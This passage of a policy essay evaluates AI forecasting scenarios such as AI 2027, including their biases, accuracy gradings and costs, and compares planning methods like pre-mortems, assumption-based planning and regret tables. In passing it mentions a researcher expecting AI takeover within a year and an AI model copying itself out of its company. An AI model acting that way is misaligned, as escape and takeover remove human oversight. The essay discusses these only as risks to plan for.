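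None of these studies used *AI 2027* or measured how readers judge whether a government could carry out a policy. The laboratory results give good reason to expect a bias, but its size among readers of AI scenarios is unknown.

### Four costs and their remedies

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of its method in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Two mainly affect the writer. One is illusory confidence, in which filling in details makes the writer feel surer while they remain confused about the parts the story skips. The other is anchoring, or giving too much weight to the scenario one has written. A footnote attributes anchoring to the simulation heuristic, the tendency to judge events more likely when they are easy to imagine. A writer who has spent months on a story in which a plan succeeds may also become attached to the plan.

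The other two affect the reader. A scenario takes longer to read than a list of principles, which matters to a busy official. Readers can also get stuck on details, because a story doesn't show which parts its author is sure of or which parts the conclusion depends on. The project notes that it would be awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI".

The project suggests a short list of the main ideas for busy officials. This is sensible, but an official who reads only the list will see the recommendations without the steps meant to test them. The list would be more useful if each recommendation came with the step most likely to fail.

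The project relies partly on outside reviewers to reduce illusory confidence. *AI 2027* had many reviewers, and they can certainly find gaps. But reviewers who start by reading the story may also be anchored by it, as the transport experts were after one morning. To limit this, a few could write down their own estimates before reading the draft. The project also argues that writing a scenario clears up more confusion than abstract argument does. This is plausible, and the missing verification technology is a good example, but the project does not compare the two methods.

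Its remedy for anchoring is to choose policies that would work in many plausible worlds and to write more scenarios. It has written more scenarios, but *AI 2040* tells Plan A as a long story and only sketches Plan S. If detail makes a future seem more likely, readers will tend to favour Plan A for a reason unrelated to its merits. Two stories of equal length would make the comparison fairer, even if both were short.

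The project recommends footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements for readers who get stuck on details. *AI 2027* had all of these, but they didn't prevent the best-known misunderstanding about it.

### The year in the title

When the team began writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the arrival of AGI was 2027, so the story has AGI arrive that year. Later modelling and new evidence moved his median to 2028 before publication. By his account, the team considered delaying the story's events by about a year, but decided that this would take a lot of time and wouldn't really change the implications. The team would have rewritten the story if 2027 had come to seem implausible. The first footnote mentions the later estimate, and Kokotajlo explained it to at least one journalist.

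Many readers still took 2027 as the date by which the authors expected AGI, rather than the single most likely year. Kokotajlo has said he didn't expect people to make such a big deal of the difference. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, he and his colleagues added a note to the scenario's front page explaining that they don't know exactly when AGI will arrive, that 2027 was their modal (most likely) year, and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

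The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the other 45% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that AGI has arrived by the end of that year is only 30%. That chance doesn't pass 50% until 2029, which is the median.

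The authors were open about their estimates, and setting a story in the most likely year is a reasonable choice. But people who repeat the title without having read the story won't see a footnote. A clarifying sentence near the top of the first page would have been easy to add and might have prevented much of the confusion.

The team was probably right that one year made little difference to the story's account of how AI could become dangerous, but a year matters more to a policy timetable. If each approval takes two weeks, an agency could obtain 26 more in sequence with an extra year. A legislator who expects AGI in 2027 may also see no point in a three-year course for inspectors that would be well worth funding if AGI were expected in 2030.

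### Whether a governance document should persuade

A persuasive story can help people who want governments to prepare for advanced AI. Officials can't learn from a catastrophe that hasn't happened, and an accurate report won't change a budget if nobody reads it. A vivid scenario may get officials to take the possibility seriously enough to ask for evidence. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right, which is much harder with a vague warning.

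The counterargument is that stories persuade partly through features unrelated to their truth. Tversky and Kahneman compare the scenario writer to a lawyer who guesses at a motive. The guess makes the case more coherent and convincing, but can only make it less probable. Opponents of regulation could be just as effective with a moving story about a child who dies because a licensing agency delayed a medical AI. A legislator who read stories from both sides would know little more about which outcome was more likely.

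A detailed story's persuasiveness is mostly a merit when an official is deciding whether to look into a danger, because looking into it takes little effort. It becomes a defect when the official is choosing between policies or setting a date, because those decisions depend on how likely different outcomes are, and a story distorts the official's sense of that. The AI Futures Project compares its method to the way generals spell out competing war plans in detail, which is a good model for the second kind of decision. Generals can compare the plans, and they read a rival's plan to find its faults. Someone reading *AI 2027* at home has no rival plans to compare it with and usually isn't inclined to look for faults.

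### Why dull failures are easy to miss

Implementation is mostly dull, which makes it hard to dramatize. The Oversight Committee's 6–4 vote in *AI 2027* makes an excellent scene, with a few named people, a deadline and two possible endings. An agency that advertises for engineers and gets three applicants is much harder to write about, though its failure to hire may matter as much as the vote to whether the law works.

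Tversky and Kahneman identified a deeper reason. A plan succeeds through a chain of steps that each look likely, which makes a good story. It can fail in many ways, each unlikely, and no single story covers them all. People who judge by stories therefore tend to overestimate the chance of success, even when success and failure are equally probable. A reader could reasonably find each of the licensing law's six failure stories far-fetched and wrongly conclude that the law would probably work, even though the chance of at least one failure is 62%.

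Tetlock's exercise suggests a partial correction, like Schoemaker's idea of setting one bias against another. If people give too much weight to possibilities they have considered one by one, a planner can list the six failures separately and ask people to estimate the chance of each. These estimates may be too high, so the planner should also ask for the chance that none of the failures happens and check that the answers are consistent.

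Writers can also make a dull failure easier to picture. Instead of stating that the agency is short of staff, they could describe the day its only engineer who can read a server log accepts a job at the company she inspects. Readers would be more likely to remember the staffing problem, but they would probably overestimate the chance that she leaves.

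## What scenario work costs and what it has achieved

A scenario that distorts its readers' judgement could still be worth writing if it takes little time to write, turns out to be accurate, or leads officials to better decisions. The large AI scenarios have taken a lot of time. The best known has been fairly accurate so far, and many people have read it. It is much harder to find a decision that anyone made differently because of a scenario.

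### Months of work

The Centre for Future Generations began inviting outside experts in the summer of 2024, showed them a first draft in September, held feedback sessions in November and collected comments until April 2025. Twenty experts took part, but some key people were too busy to join at first, and a few who had agreed couldn't stay involved throughout. People who run agencies tend to be busy, so a process this long probably loses some of the reviewers who know most about enforcement.

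The Centre names its experts but doesn't give a budget or staff hours. The AI Futures Project says only that Plan A took most of the team's time for a year. Five people wrote *AI 2027*. If a team of that size spent 70% of a year on Plan A, that was three and a half person-years of work, not counting the consultant and the reviewers. By comparison, RAND's four runs of its robot crisis took up to 50 players two hours each, or at most 100 hours in total, although RAND's staff also had to write the exercise and the report.

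There is some evidence that Plan A, a scenario about policy, delayed forecasting work, and this is the one clear case of a scenario crowding out other work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that they were mostly focused on their next big scenario but tentatively planned to update their forecasts every quarter. The second-quarter update came out in mid-August. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the delay to the rush to publish Plan A, to a post on domestic regulation, and to changes to the forecasting model.

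### Scenarios that age before anyone reads them

The Centre for Future Generations spent eight months on its scenario project, though it reckons that one or two months can substantially change where AI seems to be heading. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a competitive open-weight model after the main round of expert feedback. The Centre changed one ending of its Take-off scenario in response, but only in the final review and without structured comments from outside, so the newest material in the set had the least checking.

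Plan A, published on 9 July 2026, soon became dated. The story puts the deal between the United States and China in 2029. Four months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

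If they are right, a deal in 2029 would come at least a year too late. They still recommend the international agreement, but want an industry-wide pause first. In the story, getting from prototype inspection equipment to worldwide enforcement takes about three years, and on the new forecast governments don't have that long.

### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and colleagues said that their goal in *AI 2027* was "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to judge the scenario by its predictions. They published the first grading themselves in February 2026. For each measurable prediction, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates how fast the world has moved compared with the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and the team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

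Some of the individual results, including two from the regrading in August, were as follows.

| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
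| Leading American company's lead over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Chinese models' lag behind the best American ones in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months on one index |
| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | Apparently not by August 2026 |

The 65% depends a good deal on how the team combined the scores. It grouped 15 predictions into categories and took the average or median of the category scores, which gave 58–66%. Treating each prediction separately gives 75–84%, but seven of the 15 concern compute, and the team didn't want compute to count for so much. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central projection from the team's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the graph the team originally published, which contained an error.

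The team converted the score into new dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline in proportion. In the scenario, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the speed, those become 32 and 51 months, so the transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, so it adjusted its estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

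In August, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90%, with about 75% as a working figure. But it had also removed the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been on pace. The two figures cover different sets of predictions, so the rise from 65% to 75% isn't good evidence that progress sped up.

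In the August grading, the scenario's account of early 2026, about automated coding, scored better than its account of the middle of the year. China hadn't "woken up", as it does in the scenario, and AI companies' security was worse than in the story. The largest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, though the team wondered whether it had chosen a bad survey to measure this. These errors concern governments, companies and voters, which the team had modelled in less detail than chips.

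### How other people graded it

The *AI 2027 Tracker* gives a different view of where the scenario had gone wrong. It follows 53 predictions and is run by someone who works on AI in Hamburg and has no connection with *AI 2027*. AI agents collect the evidence, and the tracker's author approves every change of status. In April 2026, it listed 14 predictions as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as emerging and 9 as not yet testable.

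The first three groups make up 27 of the 53 predictions, or 51%. That share rises to 61% without the predictions that nobody can test yet, and to 87% without the "emerging" ones as well. The author also writes that most predictions about AI's abilities are running late, although only four of the 53 are marked "behind". Presumably many of the late ones are marked "emerging".

According to the tracker, risks were arriving before the abilities that were supposed to cause them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of unknown security flaws by itself. The tracker matches this to Agent-2 in early 2027, which makes it almost a year early. FutureSearch (2026), which had supplied independent estimates for the scenario, instead matches it to a sentence in the late 2025 section about Agent-1 becoming a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, which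 makes it a few months late. Anyone grading a scenario has to decide which sentence an event corresponds to, and that choice can change the result by a year.

*Checking in on AI-2027* examined a narrower claim about how well AI would be able to use a computer by August 2025. The original test had become obsolete, so the reviewer compared scores on a revised version. The best model the reviewer first considered was one month late and three percentage points short of the target, but another system passed it a few days later.

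The blog Second Thoughts made the most serious objection to the 65% figure, arguing that the most important prediction was how much AI would speed up AI research, and that the authors had given themselves only 17% on it. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that they had since lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the time of publication, and that it had grown about as fast as they expected from that lower starting point. Lifland added that nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so their score was an educated guess. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean that the least certain score is for the prediction that the rest of the story depends on.

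### The turn in November

But nine months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on that prediction.

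Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own forecasting model had given a speed-up that large by November a chance of under 4%. On this measure, a story from April 2025 was closer to METR's estimate than a quantitative model from August 2026, built by some of the same people with another 16 months of evidence. The result rests on one estimate with a wide range, and the authors published quickly and warned of possible errors. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a numerical model must be more accurate than a carefully researched story.

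The authors' own forecasts changed more than the scenario did. Their timelines lengthened during 2025, but by April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues had brought Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by November the whole team expected the superhuman researcher in 2027. Others were revising their views too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also covers many sceptics.

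Overall, *AI 2027* seems to have somewhat overestimated the pace of progress in 2025 and come close to events in late 2026. It did at least as well as the forecasters in a survey that the AI Futures Project uses for comparison. Those forecasters were also too optimistic about SWE-bench, predicting a score of 88% by the end of 2025 when the best was 81%, and they expected only about half the revenue that AI companies earned.

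But none of these gradings covers the events that make the scenario frightening, because those events are set in 2027 and later. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which things carry on much as before until early 2027 and another in which everything changes at once. Accurate predictions in the first story don't show that the second will happen. The METR estimate makes a sudden change more plausible, but it isn't evidence of how an oversight committee would vote or whether a regulator would enforce the result.

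A set of scenarios is even harder to grade. When the Centre for Future Generations publishes five without probabilities, one of them will usually look about right, and readers can't tell whether that reflects skill.

### Readers

Rodriguez and Cox write that millions have read *AI 2027*, including the US vice president, JD Vance. That figure probably includes many people who read only the opening or watched a video, but few policy documents of any length get close to it.

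The AI Futures Project has also had access to legislators. According to its list of posts, one of its members testified on 30 September 2026 to a US Senate subcommittee that covers disaster management. The list doesn't show whether the senators invited the witness because of a scenario, or whether any changed their minds.

### Looking for a decision

There seems to be no well-documented case of a law, a budget or an agency that exists because of an AI scenario. The clearest reported decision was internal to the AI Futures Project, which changed its own policy priorities after its draft pause turned out to need inspection technology that wasn't available. The Centre for Future Generations used its scenarios to choose twenty recommendations for Europe, and British officials have guidance on using their government's scenarios, but neither example shows that a government has changed a policy.

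This lack of evidence doesn't prove that scenarios have no effect. Politicians rarely explain what made them take a subject seriously. If Vance had announced a new AI policy the week after reading *AI 2027*, outsiders would have struggled to tell whether the scenario prompted it, because he would also have heard from companies, advisers and donors. To show that a scenario had influenced policy, they would need something like a memo in which an official proposes to fund inspectors and cites a scenario as the reason. Such memos may exist, but governments don't usually publish them.

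### What companies can and can't show

Companies have used scenarios for more than fifty years, but there is surprisingly little evidence about what organisations should do once they have a set of them. UNSW BusinessThink's *Tomorrow's decisions need yesterday's wisdom and today's AI* reports on a study by George Shinkle, Patrick Sharry and Chirag Gujarati, who found the literature "ambiguous" on this question, which executives kept asking Shinkle.

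The evidence discussed earlier is mixed. Most of Shell's critical decision centres were slow to act on the oil scenarios. The study of American transport experts found a shift towards flexible investments, but it had no comparison group.

The case studies are weaker. Ramirez and colleagues describe how scenario planning helped Fazer, a Finnish food company, and Unum, a British provider of employee benefits. Two of the four authors are managers at those companies. They report that executives questioned old assumptions and understood their uncertainties better, but they don't name an investment that either company made or cancelled as a result. Shinkle gives one such example, a medium-sized manufacturer whose executives began investing in local suppliers after reading a scenario about a year-long blockade. But Shinkle helped to develop the method, and the executives might have made the same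 investment without it after the next shipping delay.

The benefits of scenario exercises are hard to measure, partly because good preparation often has no visible result. Suppose that an exercise persuades the licensing agency to hire six engineers early, and the agency opens on time. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the exercise. Agencies that choose to hold exercises are probably better run to begin with, so comparing them with agencies that don't would make the exercises look more effective than they are. Asking participants whether the day was useful doesn't solve the problem, because most people who have given up a day will say yes.

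A large organisation could get better evidence on scenario workshops at modest cost. A ministry with twenty regional offices could pick ten at random for a workshop, give the other ten an ordinary planning session of the same length, and compare their budgets and hiring a year later. This would show whether the workshop changed what people did, but not whether it helped them handle the rare disasters that scenarios are mainly for.

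### Cheaper scenarios

If the benefits are this uncertain, there is a good case for putting less effort into scenarios. The shortest form is a single page. The researcher who tested *A Narrow Path* wrote failure stories of about a paragraph each, which led to useful questions. But a page is too short for the writer to run into many contradictions. A one-page story could have covered the whole pause in the AI Futures Project's scenario in a sentence, without revealing that the inspection technology was missing.

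The method that Ramirez and colleagues teach at Oxford saves time by starting from what managers already believe. They call this the "ghost scenario", the unstated future in which the current strategy works. Fazer's planners interviewed senior managers, listed 15 shared assumptions, and worked with management to choose the few that mattered most. Twenty senior staff spent a two-day workshop on those few. Within two months of starting, the team had about six futures that contradicted them, then dropped those that added little.

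Unum was almost as quick, starting in January 2025 and presenting its scenarios to executives in March. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposite claims, such as AI creating skilled jobs or displacing workers, and worked out a chain of events that could lead to a given outcome by 2040. The final scenarios tested two assumptions, one about demand for workers and the other about government intervention.

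This approach suits the problem of implementation rather well. The ghost scenario behind a licensing law might include the beliefs that the agency can hire engineers, that companies will report their training runs honestly and that courts won't delay the rules. Officials could list these beliefs in a morning. But the people making the list already share the outlook behind the plan, so they may leave out assumptions none of them has noticed. Fazer also found that people too easily put scenarios aside unless the company built them into its existing strategy process.

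### Drafting with language models

Both companies also used language models. Ramirez and colleagues estimate that the models cut the time needed to produce the stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. These estimates exclude the interviews and workshops, which presumably took most of the senior staff's time.

In the UNSW BusinessThink article, Shinkle says a 20-minute conversation with an AI can now produce a dozen plausible futures, where managers once needed two days away from the office. His team developed its advice over seven runs of an executive MBA course and more than a dozen consulting sessions. The team recommends asking the model for scenarios directly, having it first identify trends and then uncertainties, or adding a round in which it criticises its own work. People then check whether the results make sense for their organisation. The team improved the method through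 repeated use but didn't test whether managers who used it made better decisions.

The team also offers a way to decide how to respond to each scenario. Managers score it from 1 to 5 on its probability, its effect on the current business, its urgency and how much it would disrupt the strategy. The score includes probability despite the rule that scenarios should be plausible and not probable. Managers then compare the total with the risk they are able and willing to take, and choose whether to act now, plan an action for later, prepare a fallback, watch for signals or ignore the scenario.

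Many planners already use these tools. In a mid-2025 survey of 167 foresight experts by the World Economic Forum and the OECD, 63% of those using AI said they used it to develop scenarios. But 93% of private-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in this work, compared with 53% of those in the public sector. Government planners, who would have to plan a licensing agency, may therefore be slower to benefit.

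Fast drafting would help keep scenarios current, since one that takes two weeks has less time to go out of date than one that takes eight months. The main drawback is that writers miss what they would have learned by struggling with the draft. A model asked for a story about a licensing law can easily write that the agency opens in spring, and an official who only reads the result may not ask who works there. Officials can reduce this problem by asking the model for objections, as both companies did. Fazer asked why a future might not be plausible, and Unum asked for evidence against each assumption.

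Models also make it easy to add unchecked detail. Unum turned its scenarios into three-minute videos, which its executives found engaging. A video of life in 2040 probably makes that future seem more likely without adding any evidence for it.

### Whether the effort was misplaced

These figures are only a partial answer to the commenter who wanted the AI Futures Project to do less forecasting and more practical planning, because a year of a small team's time is a large commitment. Plan A took roughly three and a half person-years of work, enough to staff the twelve-person licensing agency for about three and a half months.

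Plan A was itself an attempt at planning. Between August and November 2026, after it was published, the AI Futures Project published three proposals on regulating or monitoring AI development, and one of its members testified in the Senate. This is some evidence that scenario writers go on to do more than write scenarios. The evidence is limited because nobody knows whether the year spent drafting Plan A improved the proposals, or whether the team could have written them a year earlier without it.

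The figures are even less informative about the field as a whole. They cover a few groups, mostly without budgets, and don't include any proposal on staffing or enforcement that a funder rejected in favour of a scenario. The next team to write a large scenario could make the question easier to answer by recording its hours, the work it postponed, and which officials asked for a meeting after reading the scenario.

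## Methods that test whether a plan can be carried out

A scenario writer can include an understaffed agency or a broken treaty, but the usual methods of writing scenarios don't prompt anyone to look for such problems. In some other procedures, planners start with the plan and look for what could stop it from working. Most of these procedures take little work compared with a year of writing, and a planner can use them alongside a scenario or build them into one.

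### The pre-mortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for teams whose members have doubts about a plan but keep quiet about them. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how to run one. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Working alone for a few minutes, everyone writes down every reason they can think of, especially the ones they would normally be too polite to mention. Then each person in turn, starting with the project manager, reads out one reason that nobody has given yet, until the team has recorded them all. Afterwards the project manager reviews the list for ways to strengthen the plan.

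For the licensing law, the leader might say that three years have passed, a company has just finished a huge unlicensed training run, and the agency learned about it from a newspaper. The recruiter writes that nobody accepted the salary, the lawyer writes that the first court case took fourteen months, and a junior engineer writes that her manager was hoping for a job at the company. She probably would not have said this if someone had just asked whether she had any concerns.

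Two of Klein's examples involve failures that AI scenarios tend to leave out. At a very large company, one executive explained the imagined failure of a billion-dollar environmental project by suggesting that people had lost interest when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency's revised policies. In a military software project, a team member who had said nothing during a long opening meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

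### What the 30% figure measures

People who recommend pre-mortems often say that the method improves foresight by 30%. Klein takes the number from a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. In his account, people who imagine that an event has already happened are 30% better able to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes".

As Collins points out in *The premortem*, the study found only that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so the study doesn't support the word "correctly". A team that would have listed ten reasons might list thirteen, but the extra three could be better or worse than the rest.

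Later experiments mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown against H1N1 flu under five conditions. According to Collins, students in the pre-mortem group, who assumed the plan had failed, lost about twice as much confidence in it as those who listed pros and cons, or only cons. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group. Perhaps those students had found better fixes, or perhaps they just felt better for having dealt with their worries. Nobody carried out the plan, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident to begin with.

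A smaller experiment gave a similar result. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, showed 53 students a university's plan to respond to a possible security breach by giving everyone five days to change their email password. Some students imagined that the plan had failed completely (the pre-mortem group), some imagined that it had succeeded, and the rest did an unrelated task. Only the pre-mortem group's confidence differed from that of the students doing the unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, people who did the pre-mortem in groups lost no more confidence than people who did it alone. With samples this small, the experiments could have missed a real difference, but an official who can't arrange a meeting may still benefit from doing a pre-mortem alone.

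The most useful evidence comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes, because it compared the teams' answers with a real case. Teams of four to six, drawn from 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. A panel of senior faculty judged the lists without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that did a pre-mortem found more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and suggested more effective changes to the plan. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that people had missed in the real case. However, hardware engineers had a good idea of how a torpedo could go wrong, and fewer people have comparable experience of inspecting AI companies.

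Pre-mortems can also lead people to blame failure on things outside their control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports four studies in which a total of 2,345 people predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. The pre-mortem reduced their overconfidence, especially compared with imagining success. But they blamed more of their imagined failures on outside causes, such as luck or the weather, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These were individuals, mostly thinking about their own predictions and goals, so a project team might behave differently. But a public agency can also blame outside bodies, such as a court or a legislature. The leader could reduce the problem by asking, for each reason on the list, what the agency could have done about it and when.

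A pre-mortem doesn't rank the items it lists by importance, and the list depends on who takes part. Ten policy analysts may never think of the laptop problem. But the exercise is quick. Patty McDermott of MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, says that a team can finish one in under 30 minutes. The Alliance for Decision Education suggests one to two hours, soon after the team has outlined the project, because people facing a deadline tend to avoid hard truths. A two-hour pre-mortem with ten people takes 20 hours of staff time.

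### Assumption-based planning

RAND researchers led by James Dewar developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The planner begins by listing the plan's assumptions, which can be found, for example, by looking for the word "will". "The agency will inspect every licensed site twice a year" depends on the agency having inspectors, site owners letting them in, and the inspectors being able to make sense of the records.

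The planner then keeps the assumptions that are both load-bearing, meaning the plan would need major changes without them, and vulnerable, meaning something plausible could break them during the plan's lifetime. For each one, the planner chooses a signpost, a shaping action that makes the assumption more likely to hold, and a hedge in case it fails. For the licensing law, part of the result might look like this.

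| Assumption | Signpost | Shaping action | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency can hire 40 engineers within a year | Fewer than 15 have accepted offers after six months | Pay close to industry salaries | A university laboratory does the first inspections |
| Companies report their runs honestly | A site uses far more electricity than its reported runs need | Protect employees who report cheating | A legal right to records from utilities and cloud providers |
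| Courts leave the rules in force | A judge agrees to consider suspending them | Put the compute threshold in the law itself | The largest companies agree in advance to report voluntarily |
| The next government keeps the law | A major party promises to repeal it | Find sponsors in both main parties | A second country where the companies operate passes matching rules |

A signpost is useful only if it leaves time to act. Suppose the first inspections are due in month twelve and a contract with the university laboratory takes four months to negotiate. If the agency checks its hiring in month six, the laboratory can be ready by month ten, but if it waits until month ten to check, the laboratory will be two months late. Signposts that depend on secret activity by a company or foreign government are harder to choose, because the first visible sign may be the failure itself.

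The exercise works only for assumptions that somebody notices, and a tidy list can make people forget the others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Overconfidence* describes a study in which hospitality managers used a diagram to judge the likely causes of a problem. The researchers removed six of the twelve causes from one branch of the diagram. Managers aware of the missing causes should have given much more weight to the last category, "all other", but the weight hardly increased. An official who has written down four assumptions about a licensing law may likewise feel that the list is nearly complete. Holding the pre-mortem first, with a few people who had no part in writing the plan, should help.

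A table like this also deals with assumptions one at a time, though a single event can make several of them false. A new government might cut the engineers' pay, stop defending the rules in court and then repeal the law. A small team could probably do the analysis in a few days. Hedges cost more, because the university laboratory will want to be paid for staying available. Ministers may also resent spending money on a failure they have promised won't happen.

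Larsen's list of assumptions for Plan A and Fazer's "ghost scenario" both cover the first part of this work.

### Robust decision making

Officials who have a list of weak assumptions still need to know whether a different policy would do better. Robust decision making lets them compare policies without first agreeing on a forecast. According to Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026), people who predict first and act afterwards may never agree on a prediction, and so do nothing, or may commit to one that turns out to be wrong.

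Analysts who use robust decision making start by choosing the policies to compare, the uncertainties that could affect them, and a measure of success. They build a computer model that estimates how well each policy does under any combination of those uncertainties, and run it hundreds or thousands of times. Then they look for what the failures have in common, change the policy to deal with it, and run the model again. They leave probabilities until the end, when they ask whether the conditions in which a policy fails are likely enough to change the choice.

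A small model of the licensing agency shows how this can find a breaking point. Suppose that inspecting one training run takes two engineers three weeks, and that each engineer works 45 weeks a year. An agency with twelve engineers can then inspect 90 runs a year. If the analysts vary the number of large runs from 20 to 200 a year, the law works up to 90, above which the agency misses some runs. A fuller model would also vary hiring, evasion and legal delays. A search algorithm might then find that most failures occur when the agency has fewer than 20 engineers *and* spends more than a year in court, a pattern that would be hard to see by reading the results one at a time.

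### A regret table

Someone without a computer model can do a rough version by hand. Suppose an official is comparing three policies. A strict cap bans training runs above a certain size. A reporting rule allows them but requires companies to report each one to the government. The third policy combines the strict cap with a fallback, in which companies agree in advance to report their runs and admit outside auditors if the cap stops working.

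The official scores each policy from 0 to 100 in three futures that differ only in how well people carry the policy out. The regret, in brackets, is the gap between a policy's score and the best score available in that future. The scores are made up for illustration.

| Policy | Works as designed | Weak enforcement | Collapse in year five | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap | 80 (0) | 30 (20) | 5 (35) | 35 |
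| Reporting rule | 60 (20) | 50 (0) | 40 (0) | 20 |
| Strict cap with fallback | 75 (5) | 45 (5) | 35 (5) | 5 |

An official who considers only the first future will choose the strict cap, which scores 80. Across all three futures, the cap with a fallback has by far the smallest maximum regret, though it isn't the best policy in any of them. Someone who cared only about avoiding the worst result would choose the reporting rule, since its lowest score is 40.

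The table can also show how precisely the official needs to know the probabilities. If the chance that the policy works as designed is below 25%, the reporting rule has the highest average score, however the remaining chance divides between weak enforcement and collapse. Between 25% and 75%, the fallback version scores highest. The strict cap scores highest only above a threshold that falls between 75% and 86%, depending on how the remaining chance divides. Two officials who put the chance at 40% and 70% can therefore agree on the fallback version despite their different estimates.

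But the fallback can also fail. If the companies ignore their promise when the cap collapses, the third policy scores 5 in that future and has a largest regret of 35, no better than the strict cap. On these numbers, the fallback needs a better than even chance of working after a collapse for the third policy to keep its advantage over the reporting rule. A planner who adds "with an agreed fallback" without asking who would enforce it leaves the plan open to the same kind of failure.

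The scores are the weakest part of the method. Nobody has a good way to decide that weak enforcement of a strict cap should score 30. A computer model has the same problem, because someone still has to estimate how much a demoralised inspectorate misses. Scenario writers have found chips and training runs easier to represent than a minister's loss of interest, and modellers will too. A model also can't reveal a failure caused by something it leaves out.

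A table like the one above takes an afternoon to make. A proper model needs people who can build one and probably several months of their time, although free software can run the simulations. Mengesha notes that some government bodies already use measures of robustness in related fields, and cites a study of British state support for nuclear power. AI policy seems to have had little work of this kind. Such work would make most sense for questions with many measurable parts, such as how many inspectors a treaty needs.

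### When several organisations have to act at once

A fallback that involves several companies will work only if each knows what the others will do. Mengesha raises a similar concern about the safety policies that AI companies publish, though not about scenario planning. In these policies, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what protections they will apply. Mengesha thinks the policies concentrate on prevention and neglect what happens when prevention fails. He accepts that prevention matters more, but argues that extra effort now would achieve more in preparing a shared response, because so few people have worked on it.

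He gives the companies credit for clear internal triggers, named decision-makers and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards. But they plan separately from one another, and for one type of danger at a time. His examples of what this can miss include an AI model that copies itself out of its company but fails to improve itself, and a cyberattack that also disrupts safety procedures in biological laboratories. In a real crisis, the people who need to coordinate would be discussing such a case for the first time, or without knowing how the others were reasoning.

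European officials in RAND's exercises argued about terms because they had no agreed threshold for a national AI crisis. Other fields have set rules in advance. Under the International Health Regulations, countries must report certain health threats within a fixed time. Nuclear officials have a standard scale for classifying incidents, so they don't have to argue about terms in an emergency. Those systems took decades to build, and people often improved them after accidents. Mengesha doubts that AI governance can safely learn that way.

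His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would keep a library of scenarios covering technical, economic and security problems. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for the scenarios that concern them, stating what would trigger a response, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and overlaps, and suggest changes. The library would be revised based on drills and real incidents.

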